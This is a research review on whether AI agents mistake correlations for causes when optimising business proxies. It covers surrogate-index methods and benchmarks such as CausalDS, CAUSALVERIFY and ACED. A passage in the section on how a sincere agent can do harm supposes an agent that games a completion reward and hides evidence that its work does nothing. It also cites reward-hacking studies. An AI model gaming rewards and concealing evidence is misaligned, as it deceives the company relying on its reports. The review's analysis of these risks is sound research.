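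Such reversals seem uncommon. Most of the experts at Sigerson's workshop did not consider them a common concern, and Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts named changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests as exceptions. Facebook, for example, gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

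This record should reassure a company whose agent makes small changes of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence about an agent that searches widely for anything that moves the proxy. Companies usually stop tests that look bad early, so few of those tests yield long-term results. The workshop participants agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. One of them gave the example of a team whose past experiments may show that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. The team could then send users a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement and break the correlation that made it a useful proxy.

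### Checking a proxy against past data

Companies can check a proxy before they trust it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a forecast of the long-term outcome. An analyst first fits a model to older records in which the long-term outcome is available. The model then makes a forecast for each participant in a new experiment, and the difference between the average forecasts in the two arms is the estimated long-term effect. The method rests on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out:

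- **Unconfoundedness:** within groups that share the same recorded traits, assignment to treatment in the experiment is as good as random.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment carries no information about the long-term outcome beyond what the short-term measures and recorded traits contain. This is Prentice's criterion extended to several measures.
- **Comparability:** the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment.

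Adding more short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible because they capture more of the ways a treatment can work. But it does not remove a hidden common cause of short-term and long-term behaviour, such as how much free time a user has. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such a cause leads to overestimates of the long-term effect.

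The index has worked well in some tests. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But a targeting rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

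In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of a metric at Netflix to predict its average over 63 days. Conclusions based on this surrogate index agreed with those from the full data about 95% of the time, and the index never recommended a change that the full data showed to be significantly harmful. Of the changes it would have launched, 79% were significant improvements at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all such improvements. These figures overstate how well proxies work in general. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always concluding "no clear effect" would have agreed with the full data 79% of the time. The first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average, which gives this proxy a built-in link to the goal that a checklist does not have to renewals.

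Experts at the workshop preferred to learn proxies from past experiments rather than from ordinary records, but this can also go wrong. Suppose the checklist company ran hundreds of tests of changes that had no effect. In some tests, one arm would by chance get a few more keen subscribers, and so have both more finishers and more renewals. An agent that compared results across these tests would find about 39 extra renewals for every 100 extra finishers, the same misleading gap as in the original table. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to split the users of each experiment at random into two groups and measure the effect on the proxy in one and the effect on the goal in the other, so that the chance differences in the two groups are unrelated.

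A proxy must also respond strongly enough for a short test to detect a change. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds that more sensitive proxies tend to follow the long-term goal less well. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's past tests to find the best weighted combination of several proxies. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses past tests to count how often each metric gives a false positive, misses a real effect or gets the effect's direction wrong. When a test also measures the goal, but imprecisely, Chou's *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) recommends a weighted combination of the goal and the proxy, with more weight on the goal in larger experiments and more on the proxy when it is a better one. Netflix has applied this method.

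All of these methods assume that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. Perhaps the company's past redesigns made the product easier to use, which raised both completion and renewals. Completion would then be a good proxy for judging another redesign but useless for judging the script. A company that relies on simulated customers' answers has to make the same kind of assumption, because simulated customers are surrogates too.

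### How a sincere agent can do harm

None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. The argument that causal misidentification is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, can run as follows:

1. The company wants renewals, and the agent adopts that goal.
2. Renewals take a year to come in, so the agent looks for something it can improve sooner.
3. The records show a strong correlation between completion and renewals, and the agent takes it for an effect.
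4. Given this belief, raising completion is the sensible thing to do, and a competent agent does it thoroughly.
5. Completion goes up in every test, so the agent grows more confident, although no test has checked its belief.
6. The agent applies the plan to all customers. Other companies that use the same model may make the same mistake at the same time.

The damage includes the cost of the plan, the better ideas it displaced and any side effects, such as the deaths in CAST. Questioning the agent about its motives would not uncover the problem, because the agent believes what it tells the company. Greater skill at carrying out plans makes the damage worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially important for AI because their size depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. The weak point of the argument is the claim that agents mistake such correlations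 for effects, which only tests on agents can establish.

An agent could also run the checklist script knowing that it does nothing for renewals, if the company rewards the agent for completing checklists. This is gaming, a form of adversarial Goodhart. The logs might look identical to those of an agent that sincerely believes the script works, but the two agents should react differently to evidence that it doesn't. The sincere agent would stop running the script, while the gaming agent would continue for as long as completion was rewarded and would have a reason to hide the evidence. Better causal information helps with sincere error, but gaming calls for a different reward or closer monitoring.

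*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same distinction for the training of language models. A reward model scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. If informative answers are both longer and better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats this separately from a model deliberately manipulating its scores, and says that the models of 2022 could not do that but later ones might.

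### When the reward contains the mistake

In that example, the mistaken correlation is in the reward, so a model can be right about what earns reward and still do the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated pairs of robot movements, labelled the better one in each pair according to a known true reward, and trained a network to infer the reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

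| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse robot higher than the better one. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot moved far faster than anything in those data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot. In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned that moving the spoon further back was always better, even past the patient's head. The spoon's position does affect feeding, so this error is closer to extremal than to causal Goodhart.

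The held-out data came from the same kinds of movement as the training data, so high accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from familiar behaviour, but it exploited the penalty and did even worse. The experiments used small networks in simulation, with preferences generated by a formula rather than by people.

Later work applies the idea to language models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects it with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right, and agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the remedies into those that weaken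 the influence of misleading features and those that strengthen that of relevant ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a reward model using causal methods was less biased towards long answers and flattery. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a similar model's scores for mathematical answers hardly changed with length, while the standard models in the comparison gave longer answers lower scores.

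Researchers already suspected length and flattery, which made it possible to test for them. A company may have no such suspicion about its checklist.

### Whether a capable agent would notice

One can object that a capable agent would see its mistake and correct it, which is plausible in the checklist example. The agent expected 529 renewals and got 300, and the renewal rate among people with a completed checklist fell from 52.9% to 30%. If the agent had left out 100 random subscribers, it would have seen that they renewed about as often as everyone else. An agent that understood causal inference might have predicted these results and asked for a trial that measured renewals before it wrote the script.

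The agent can correct itself only if it sees the goal metric as well as the proxy and waits until the results are in. With yearly subscriptions, an agent that makes one change a week will have made about 50 before the first renewals arrive. If it applied all of them to everyone, it cannot tell from the total which ones helped. For each change, the agent therefore needs a randomly chosen group of customers who did not get it. Otherwise, it may attribute a drop in renewals to a bad year when the change caused it.

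The test also has to be large enough. If 30% of subscribers normally renew, a test needs about 33,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. The company in the example has only 1,000 subscribers, or 500 per arm. It could easily tell that the script had not raised the renewal rate by the promised 23 points. But if the pop-up reduced renewals by 54 per 1,000 subscribers, the company would miss the loss about half the time. A good analyst can get somewhat more information from each subscriber, but intelligence cannot make up for having too few of them.

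Analysis cannot reliably replace waiting for the long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play. Many methods that relied on observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. The workshop concluded that a company cannot validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments, though even a few are very useful. The checklist company could give the script to a random half of its new subscribers and withhold it from the other half until their renewals come due. Until then, the agent should report that the script raises completion and draw no conclusion about whether it raises renewals.

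## Tests with written questions and ready-made data

Researchers first tested whether language models confuse correlation with causation by asking them written questions, with no data to analyse. Two large collections of these questions, Corr2Cause and CLadder, date from 2023. In Corr2Cause, the model receives a list of which variables correlate and must work out what causes what. In CLadder, it receives a description of a small causal graph, along with the probabilities it needs, and must work out the effect of an action. Corr2Cause has 413,000 questions and CLadder has 10,000, according to *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026).

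A question in the style of Corr2Cause might read as follows. Advertising correlates with sales, and so does the weather, but advertising does not correlate with the weather, and no other variable is involved. Do sales influence advertising? The answer is no, because the weather correlates with sales, so if sales influenced advertising, advertising would correlate with the weather too. The only graph that fits has one arrow from advertising to sales and another from the weather to sales. The coupon table, with its rows for loyal and occasional customers, would make a question in the style of CLadder.

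Early models struggled with simpler problems than this, as GPT-3 did with the chains of causes in the tests by Zečević and colleagues. Models of 2026 do far better. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve of them short stories and asked for the causal graph each story described. The models failed only three times in the whole test. Their results varied much more when they had to decide from similar stories whether an effect was identifiable and how. In the easier of two exams, their pass rates on questions that needed only the story ranged from 58% to 97%.

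These stories state what causes what, so a model can draw the right graph by interpreting the text. Finding the causes behind a sales table is harder because a company's database doesn't state them.

### How CausalDS builds a test with a known answer

Tests on real data have two drawbacks. Usually nobody knows the true effect, and if the data set is famous, a model may recite the published answer like a causal parrot. CausalDS avoids both by inventing everything:

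1. A program draws a causal graph from common patterns, such as a chain or a confounder, and sometimes joins several together.
2. A language model names the variables after things in a real field, such as farming, and writes a story about how they affect each other. An automatic check compares the names and the story with the graph.
3. The program turns the graph into a structural causal model and generates a table of data from it.
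4. In the harder versions, the program withholds some variables and puts several noisy measurements in place of each. A small share of the rows also shows the true values, so that the agent can work out how the measurements relate to them.
5. The agent reads the story, writes and runs code on a computer without internet access, and saves its answer. A grading program compares the answer with the hidden model.

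The grader has the hidden model, so it can check whether an effect is identifiable. Abstention is the only correct answer when the effect isn't identifiable and a mistake otherwise, so an agent can't do well by always abstaining. The noisy measurements make an effect harder to estimate but don't change whether it is identifiable.

The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based largely on published studies and earlier test collections. The hard exam has 200, with more effects to estimate and heavier noise. Each model took each exam three times. GPT-6 Astra came first on both exams, with 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks correct on the realistic exam and 90.4% on the hard one. Claude Opus 4.8 came second on the realistic exam with 81.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second on the hard one with 85.4%. Gemma 4 26B came last on both, with 59.2% and 47.4%.

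Most of the spread in scores on the realistic exam came from abstention. The middle column of this table covers identifiable targets that the model answered. The right-hand column covers unidentifiable targets and identifiable ones on which the model wrongly abstained.

| Model | Correct when it answered an answerable question | Correct decision about abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% |
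| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% |

Several models thus answered almost every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. These percentages are rough because the realistic exam has only 16 unanswerable targets. On the hard exam, which has 56, GPT-6 Astra never gave an effect where it should have abstained, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seldom did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 still did so about half the time.

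One possible reason is that the text models are trained on rarely describes effects that nobody could identify. Of the published studies that Leban and colleagues used to set the mix of tasks, 99.6% had an identifiable effect, so the team had to add unanswerable cases by hand. Researchers tend not to publish a study whose question their data can't answer. Managers don't filter their questions this way when they ask an agent, for example, what last year's discounts achieved, so unanswerable questions are probably much more common at work than in the exam.

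### An instrument that answers a narrower question

The most common reasoning mistake in CausalDS was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not. The graders recorded it 796 times, and in 502 of these cases the graph was built around an instrument. An instrument is a variable that influences who gets the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no cause with the outcome. If a company emails a random half of its users to recommend a new feature, the email can serve as an instrument for the effect of using the feature.

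One scene concerns irrigation and soil erosion. Farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating, but they irrigate a field only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil lets water through. Permeable subsoil also reduces erosion directly, and nobody has recorded which fields have it. The agent has to say which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. It can also reply that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable in another way, or that the effect is not identifiable at all, which is the correct answer.

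To see why, suppose there are 1,000 fields, half of them permeable, and a coin toss decides whether each field's owner is offered a low or a high subsidy. The table gives invented figures for erosion in tons per hectare.

| Fields | Low subsidy | High subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable | 2 (not irrigated) | 5 (irrigated) |
| Impermeable | 6 (not irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) |
| Average erosion | 4 | 5.5 |
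| Share irrigated | 0% | 50% |

The high subsidy raises average erosion by 1.5 tons and the share of irrigated fields by 50 percentage points. The standard instrumental estimate divides one by the other:

(5.5 − 4) / (0.5 − 0) = 3

Three tons is the right answer for permeable fields, the ones whose irrigation depended on the subsidy. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. But nobody in these records irrigated an impermeable field. If irrigation would add 1 ton there, the average effect over all fields is 2 tons, and if it would add 9 tons, the average is 6. The table would be the same in both cases, so the average effect is not identifiable by Pearl's definition.

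Seven of the twelve models replied in all three runs that it was. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude Fable 5.1 once. The models' written reasoning shows that they made the mistake for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed, without support from the story, that the effect was linear and additive, which would make 3 tons correct for every field. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument might give only the local effect, but then guessed that the question came from a course whose authors expected the other answer. It added that "the problem might not be that nuanced".

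This was not an absurd guess about what an exam would expect. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, asks what effect education has on earnings, using a well-known study in which the instrument is whether a person's county has a four-year college. The expected answer is the instrument-based estimate, 0.132. CausalDS would count a similar step as an error if the question were about the average effect on everybody.

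Which effect matters depends on the decision. If the government only wants to know what the higher subsidy does to erosion, the answer is 1.5 tons, and no instrument is needed to estimate it. If the government plans to order irrigation on every field, it needs the average effect over all fields, and an agent that reports 3 tons without saying which fields that figure applies to could mislead the government badly. A company would run the same risk if it turned on a feature for everyone because the feature helped those who responded to an email.

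Models also made the opposite mistake of abstaining when the effect could be estimated. In what Pearl calls a front-door graph, a hidden common cause affects both treatment and outcome, but the treatment works only through a recorded step that the hidden cause does not directly affect. An analyst can then estimate the treatment's effect on that step and the step's effect on the outcome, and combine the two. Many models abstained because of the hidden cause. On the hard exam's front-door scenes, pass rates averaged 41% and ranged from 87% for GPT-6 Astra to 4% for Gemma 4 26B. An agent that abstains whenever something is missing is also applying a rule of thumb, and a company relying on it would miss effects it could have estimated from its records.

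### Intervals that miss the true effect

Many tasks required a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 cases out of 100. Across all models and both exams, 39% of the intervals for effects contained the true value. The figure was 79% when the agent could see every variable directly and 29% under the heaviest noise. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 46%. That model ranked first overall on the realistic exam but only fourth on the hard one, largely because of its intervals.

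Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as intervals that were centred close to the truth but too narrow. Typically, such an interval would have had to be 2.7 times as wide. This sounds better than it is, because their measure of closeness is lenient with small effects. It divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect. In one front-door scene the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. Its error by this measure is

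|−0.017 + 0.121| / (1 + 0.121) ≈ 0.09

which is well under the limit of 0.25. The estimate therefore counts as acceptable, although the model had described a real effect as "essentially null".

This was a failure of statistics more than of causal reasoning. The eight leading models all missed the true value on this scene in every run, although their code generally used a suitable method. Noisy measurements had weakened the relation between the variables, and the models did not correct for this enough. More generally, in 94% of the cases where these models got the size of an identifiable effect materially wrong, their first causal plan fitted the graph. Better treatment of measurement error might help with this, but a lesson on confounding would not. Until models improve at this, a company should not take the uncertainty interval in an agent's report at face value, since a harmful change and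 a harmless one can look alike if the interval is too narrow.

Some models also gave different answers when they repeated a task. In ten attempts at each of 45 tasks, GPT-6 Astra was nearly always consistent on right-or-wrong questions. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B solved most of these questions at least once, but solved far fewer in all ten attempts.

### Hints, brand names and chance patterns

CausalDS tells the agent which causal question to answer and describes the relevant causes. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how much of this help a model gets. Its 75 test questions cover common pitfalls at five levels of difficulty, using simulated data. The easiest version of a question on confounding names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

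Ten models answered the questions twice, once directly from the data and once after writing code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of points. Three statisticians regraded 150 of them, and on average their scores differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the maximum. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the points without code and 43% with it. As the hints disappeared, its score fell from 61% to 18% without code, and from 57% to 33% with code. Code helped most on questions about confounding and selection bias, where it raised o4-mini's score from 41% to 62%.

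The decline is probably the most important result for a business. Someone who can tell an agent to adjust for customer loyalty has already done the hard part of the analysis. The manager who needs the agent most would ask "did the coupon work?", the hardest version of the question and the one that got the worst answers in this test.

Du and colleagues also simulated data on a drink that was either good or bad for health and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and effect. Each model was right in two of the four cases, the average expected from guessing. A column name such as "loyalty_reward" might mislead an agent in the same way.

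In another trial, the models were given real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they showed a bias in favour of men. All the tested models answered wrongly. They either treated the raw gap in success rates as bias or explained it through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the total reverses within groups, although the paradox did not apply. A proper analysis found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline, so the models had produced a false positive.

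All of these models are now old. Leban and colleagues found that results on CausalDS stayed stable when they changed only the story and variable names, which suggests that newer agents depend less on such labels. But they didn't design their test to make a name contradict the data, so it doesn't rule out the problem.

### Choosing a study design and the right columns

When nobody ran an experiment, economists and political scientists look for situations that resemble one. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that got a treatment with the change in a group that did not, assuming that both would have followed parallel trends without the treatment. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. For example, if a shop gives free delivery on orders over $50, customers who just qualified should be similar to those who just missed out. Choosing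 such a design requires causal reasoning before any calculation.

Sawarni and colleagues graded the two steps separately on 174 questions, most of them from published political science research and the rest from textbooks. A leading LLM picked the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got every required detail right in only 38%. These details include which columns to adjust for. A design fails if the model leaves out a necessary confounder or includes a variable that the treatment itself changes, such as the site visits in the coupon example.

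CauSciBench, the collection with the question about college and wages, shows the same weakness. It has over 300 questions from published research, textbooks and simulations. GPT-5-mini's score for choosing a method averaged 54 out of 100 on real studies and 82 on both textbook and simulated examples. On the real studies, four OpenAI models identified the right outcome column at least 93% of the time and the right treatment column at least 78%, but their accuracy on the columns to adjust for was 49% to 55%. Of the four, o3 was best at choosing a method, with a score of 65, while GPT-4o-mini scored 18.

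Models often fell back on ordinary regression, which fits a straight-line relation between treatment and outcome while holding the chosen columns constant. If confounders are missing from those columns, regression estimates only a correlation, though it still reports a standard error. *CauSciBench* describes this as a tendency to default to methods that capture correlation. This is direct evidence of causal misidentification, although it comes mostly from models of 2024 and 2025. The drop from textbook to real data also suggests that scores on clean examples may overstate how well models would do on a company's tables, which are closer to the data in real studies.

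Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, gave models no data and tested whether they could plan a study. For each of 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms, they gave the models a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research. The models had to propose a design, choose variables, state the assumptions and say how they would check them. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and chose the same statistical model as the published study in 49.3% of cases. STRIDES, a system that divides the work of proposing, carrying out and criticising a design among several agents, improved scores by up to 25.1%.

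A proposal can differ from the published design and still be sound, since two competent economists might study the same tax reform in different ways. The score therefore probably understates how many proposals were defensible. It is also weak evidence of whether a model could carry out the study it planned.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong effect

*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents' work through to the final estimate. It distinguishes four things an agent can get right: the general method, the detailed design, code that runs, and an estimate of the intended effect. In one part of the test, seven models each wrote code for 100 simulated data sets. The code ran in 426 of the 700 attempts. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed the check on the estimate, 40 because the estimate was too far off and 26 because the output contained no usable estimate.

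An estimate counted as "too far off" if its error exceeded 50% of the reference value. With a limit of 10% instead, the share of failures rises to 27.2%. Each model also had to write its code in a single reply of limited length, and some replies broke off before the end. An agent that can run its code, read the error message and try again should crash less often, but a wrong estimate produces no error message.

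Checking the agent's prose didn't help much either. By a simple keyword count, 67.8% of answers with a correct estimate stated the true direction of the effect, as did 60.0% of those with a wrong estimate. Agreement between models can mislead as well. On one task in an early trial, models from two companies both reported an effect of 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428, because they made the same mistake in a regression discontinuity analysis.

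In another part of the test, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of design contributed to the models' errors. Nine models read summaries of real studies, and each committed to a design before seeing any data. They then wrote code to apply it to simulated data with the same causal structure. They got both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0% of cases. This rose to 51.5% when the researchers replaced the model's design with the reference design.

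Some of that gain may have little to do with causal reasoning, since the reference design also specified conventions such as how to calculate the standard error. AI agents had also helped to write the reference designs, and on the two newest pairs of study and data set, only models from the same family as those agents gained anything. Even with the right design, nearly half of the attempts failed. A company that wrote an agent's analysis plan would still need to check the result against a calculation it trusts.

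### Job-training data and five levels of help

A well-known set of job-training data shows how exact an adjustment has to be. In a randomised experiment, the National Supported Work Demonstration, training raised participants' 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. Researchers have long used this figure to test methods for observational data. They replace the experiment's control group with people from a general survey and check whether the method still finds the effect.

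The people in the surveys earned far more than the trainees, so a plain comparison makes training appear to have *reduced* earnings, by $15,205 with one survey (PSID) and by $8,498 with another (CPS). With PSID, an adjustment must raise the estimate by about $17,000 to reach the true effect. An adjustment that removed 95% of the bias would still give only about half of the true effect.

Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, used these data to test oci-agent, a system that Netflix built and released for this type of analysis. They kept the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the analysis plan the same and gave the model five levels of help:

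1. The plan, a small sample of the data, and the location of the full file.
2. The plan with the whole data set pasted into the prompt.
3. The plan and the ability to write and run code, using any method.
4. The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning, one of the methods in the Facebook study.
5. The full oci-agent system.

At the fifth level, the model fills in a ready-made notebook that uses tested statistical software. The notebook estimates each person's chance of getting the treatment and predicts their outcome with and without it. It then combines the two into an estimate that is accurate in large samples if either part is right. It also checks whether treated and untreated people have similar traits after weighting, and whether each type of person had a reasonable chance of being in either group, which is called overlap. The model then acts as a critic and judges whether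 the estimate is reliable.

The model could have memorized the $1,794 figure, which appears in many publications, so Chou and colleagues disguised the data by resampling the rows, renaming the columns and shifting the true effect. When the model had the full data, its estimates moved with the shift instead of staying at $1,794, so it was not repeating a memorized figure.

Only the full system was reasonably accurate. Its median error was 19% of the effect with CPS and 52% with PSID, or about $340 and $930 on an effect of $1,794. At the third and fourth levels, where the model wrote its own code, it could not reliably keep the error smaller than the effect, so naming a good method was not enough to get an accurate estimate. On ten simulated data sets, the full system's estimates recovered the true effect in nine, while the model at the first level made up numbers unrelated to it.

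The critic may be as valuable as the better estimates. With PSID, it did not certify the result in 19 of 20 trials, because the survey contained too few people who resembled the trainees. On 231 simulated data sets, the 192 estimates it approved were clearly more accurate than the 39 it rejected. The system requires these checks every time, so abstention does not depend on the model recognizing its own uncertainty.

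At Netflix, Chou and colleagues used oci-agent to study whether a new type of entertainment made members more likely to keep their subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own ran a regression and wrote a polished report. When the same model used oci-agent, its estimate was only a quarter as large. Early users of anything new tend to be unusual, and most members had almost no chance of trying this product, so the system dropped members whose estimated chance of trying it was very low or very high. Nobody knows the true effect, and the smaller estimate describes only the members who remained, so some of the difference could come from measuring a different group rather than from removing a bias.

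In these tests, the model does not have to think of the confounders. For oci-agent, a person lists them in the plan, and the system assumes the list is complete. The system's checks cover only recorded traits, so an analysis could pass all of them while missing the trait that matters most. In effect, this happened in the Facebook study by Gordon and colleagues, where the data lacked the details of the advertising auctions. An agent with perfect causal reasoning could have pointed out the gap, but it would have needed an experiment to measure the effect, and none of these tests lets the agent run one.

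## Tests in which the agent chooses the experiments

An agent that can run experiments can test whether a change helps instead of inferring it from old records, but it still has to decide which change to try first and what to conclude from the result. Researchers test this by giving agents a simulated system with hidden causes and a limited number of experiments. The most detailed test of this kind is *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 12 LLMs the job of repairing failing production systems, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, and recorded every experiment the models ran.

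### A failing greenhouse and 15 experiments

In ACED-REPAIR, the part of the test that covers repairs, a system's output has dropped and the agent has to find a fix. A situation report lists about 25 controls that the agent can set and 26 signals that it can measure. Some controls, which Chen and colleagues call levers, act on the cause of the loss. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The agent can take four kinds of action:

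- **Measure** records the signals and control settings of 400 units as they currently run.
- **Intervene** sets any controls to any values on a fresh batch of 400 units and returns the results.
- **Code** runs a Python program on the data collected so far.
- **Answer** submits a recommended fix and an account of the cause.

The agent gets 32 turns and 15 experiments, so it cannot test every control separately even once.

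One of these simulated worlds is a greenhouse that yields about 690 grams per square metre per week. In the agent's measurements, canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but neither affects it. The correlations come only from a confounder the agent cannot see, the group in which the crops were planted. The problem is the irrigation, which runs at about 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting keeps the plants from getting micronutrients, which damages their leaves.

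An agent could get from the misleading correlations to a working fix like this:

1. It measures 400 units and notes everything that correlates with yield, including canopy temperature and soil moisture.
2. It raises irrigation, and nothing else, on a fresh batch. Yield goes up, and the planting groups cannot explain this because the agent chose the setting itself.
3. It tries several higher settings and finds that yield peaks at about 1,040 grams, near 25.6 pulses a day.
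4. It recommends that setting, names leaf damage as the sign of the hidden cause, and lists canopy temperature and soil moisture as decoys.

The agent can make a mistake at each step. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, so an agent might settle for one of them. Three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much, because Chen and colleagues used realistic names but assigned the causal roles at random.

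There are 540 such worlds, which cover nine causal structures. Each model tried to repair the same 54 of them, six per structure.

### How a repair is scored

The score for a recommended fix *a* is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

B(a) = max( 0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a\*) − U(∅)) )

U(a) is the expected value of the true objective if someone carries out fix a, and U(∅) is its value if nobody does anything. The best fix, a\*, comes from a computer search with full access to the hidden model. A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. If 25.6 pulses a day is the best fix in the greenhouse, a treatment that raised the yield to 900 grams would score (900 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.6 and fail, because passing requires at least 1,005 grams.

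The agent sees a reported outcome but never the true objective. The reported outcome follows the objective in most worlds. In some, one control changes the reported outcome without changing the objective, as the script that ticked off the onboarding checklist did.

A second score covers the agent's account of the cause. It averages one mark for naming a signal that tracks the hidden cause, one for listing the decoys, and one per lever for saying whether raising it helps or hurts. The account passes if it scores at least 0.8. In the greenhouse, which has two decoys and one lever, an agent that missed only one decoy would get (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and pass, but an agent that got everything right except the signal would get 0.67 and fail. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted if both the fix and the account pass.

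### Which systems the agents could repair

Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its worlds accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. The models found working fixes more often than they could explain them. Counting fixes alone, GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of worlds and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, while Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 36.5% of the full set of 540.

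The table gives the percentage of worlds each model repaired, regardless of the explanation it gave. The figures for the two GPT models are rough because they come from only six worlds per structure, each run three times. Opus 5.5 was run once on all 60 worlds.

| Structure | What makes it hard | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that merely correlates with the outcome looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
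| Selection | The records leave out some cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | A single setting gives access to the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control moves only the reported outcome | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much is as bad as too little | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
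| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Confounded reversal is the test most like the mistakes described at the start of this report. An agent that trusts the correlation will move the right control in the wrong direction, as with the win-back discount that seemed to cause cancellations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired fewer than 40% of these worlds, well below their results on the confounded chain.

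All three models repaired more than 70% of the worlds with the surrogate trap, which is better than one might expect from the history of proxies in medicine. They may not have recognised the trap, however. An agent that set the true lever correctly and also moved the useless control would still pass, because the useless control does not change the true objective. A company whose agent did this would pay for both changes and might credit the wrong one for the improvement.

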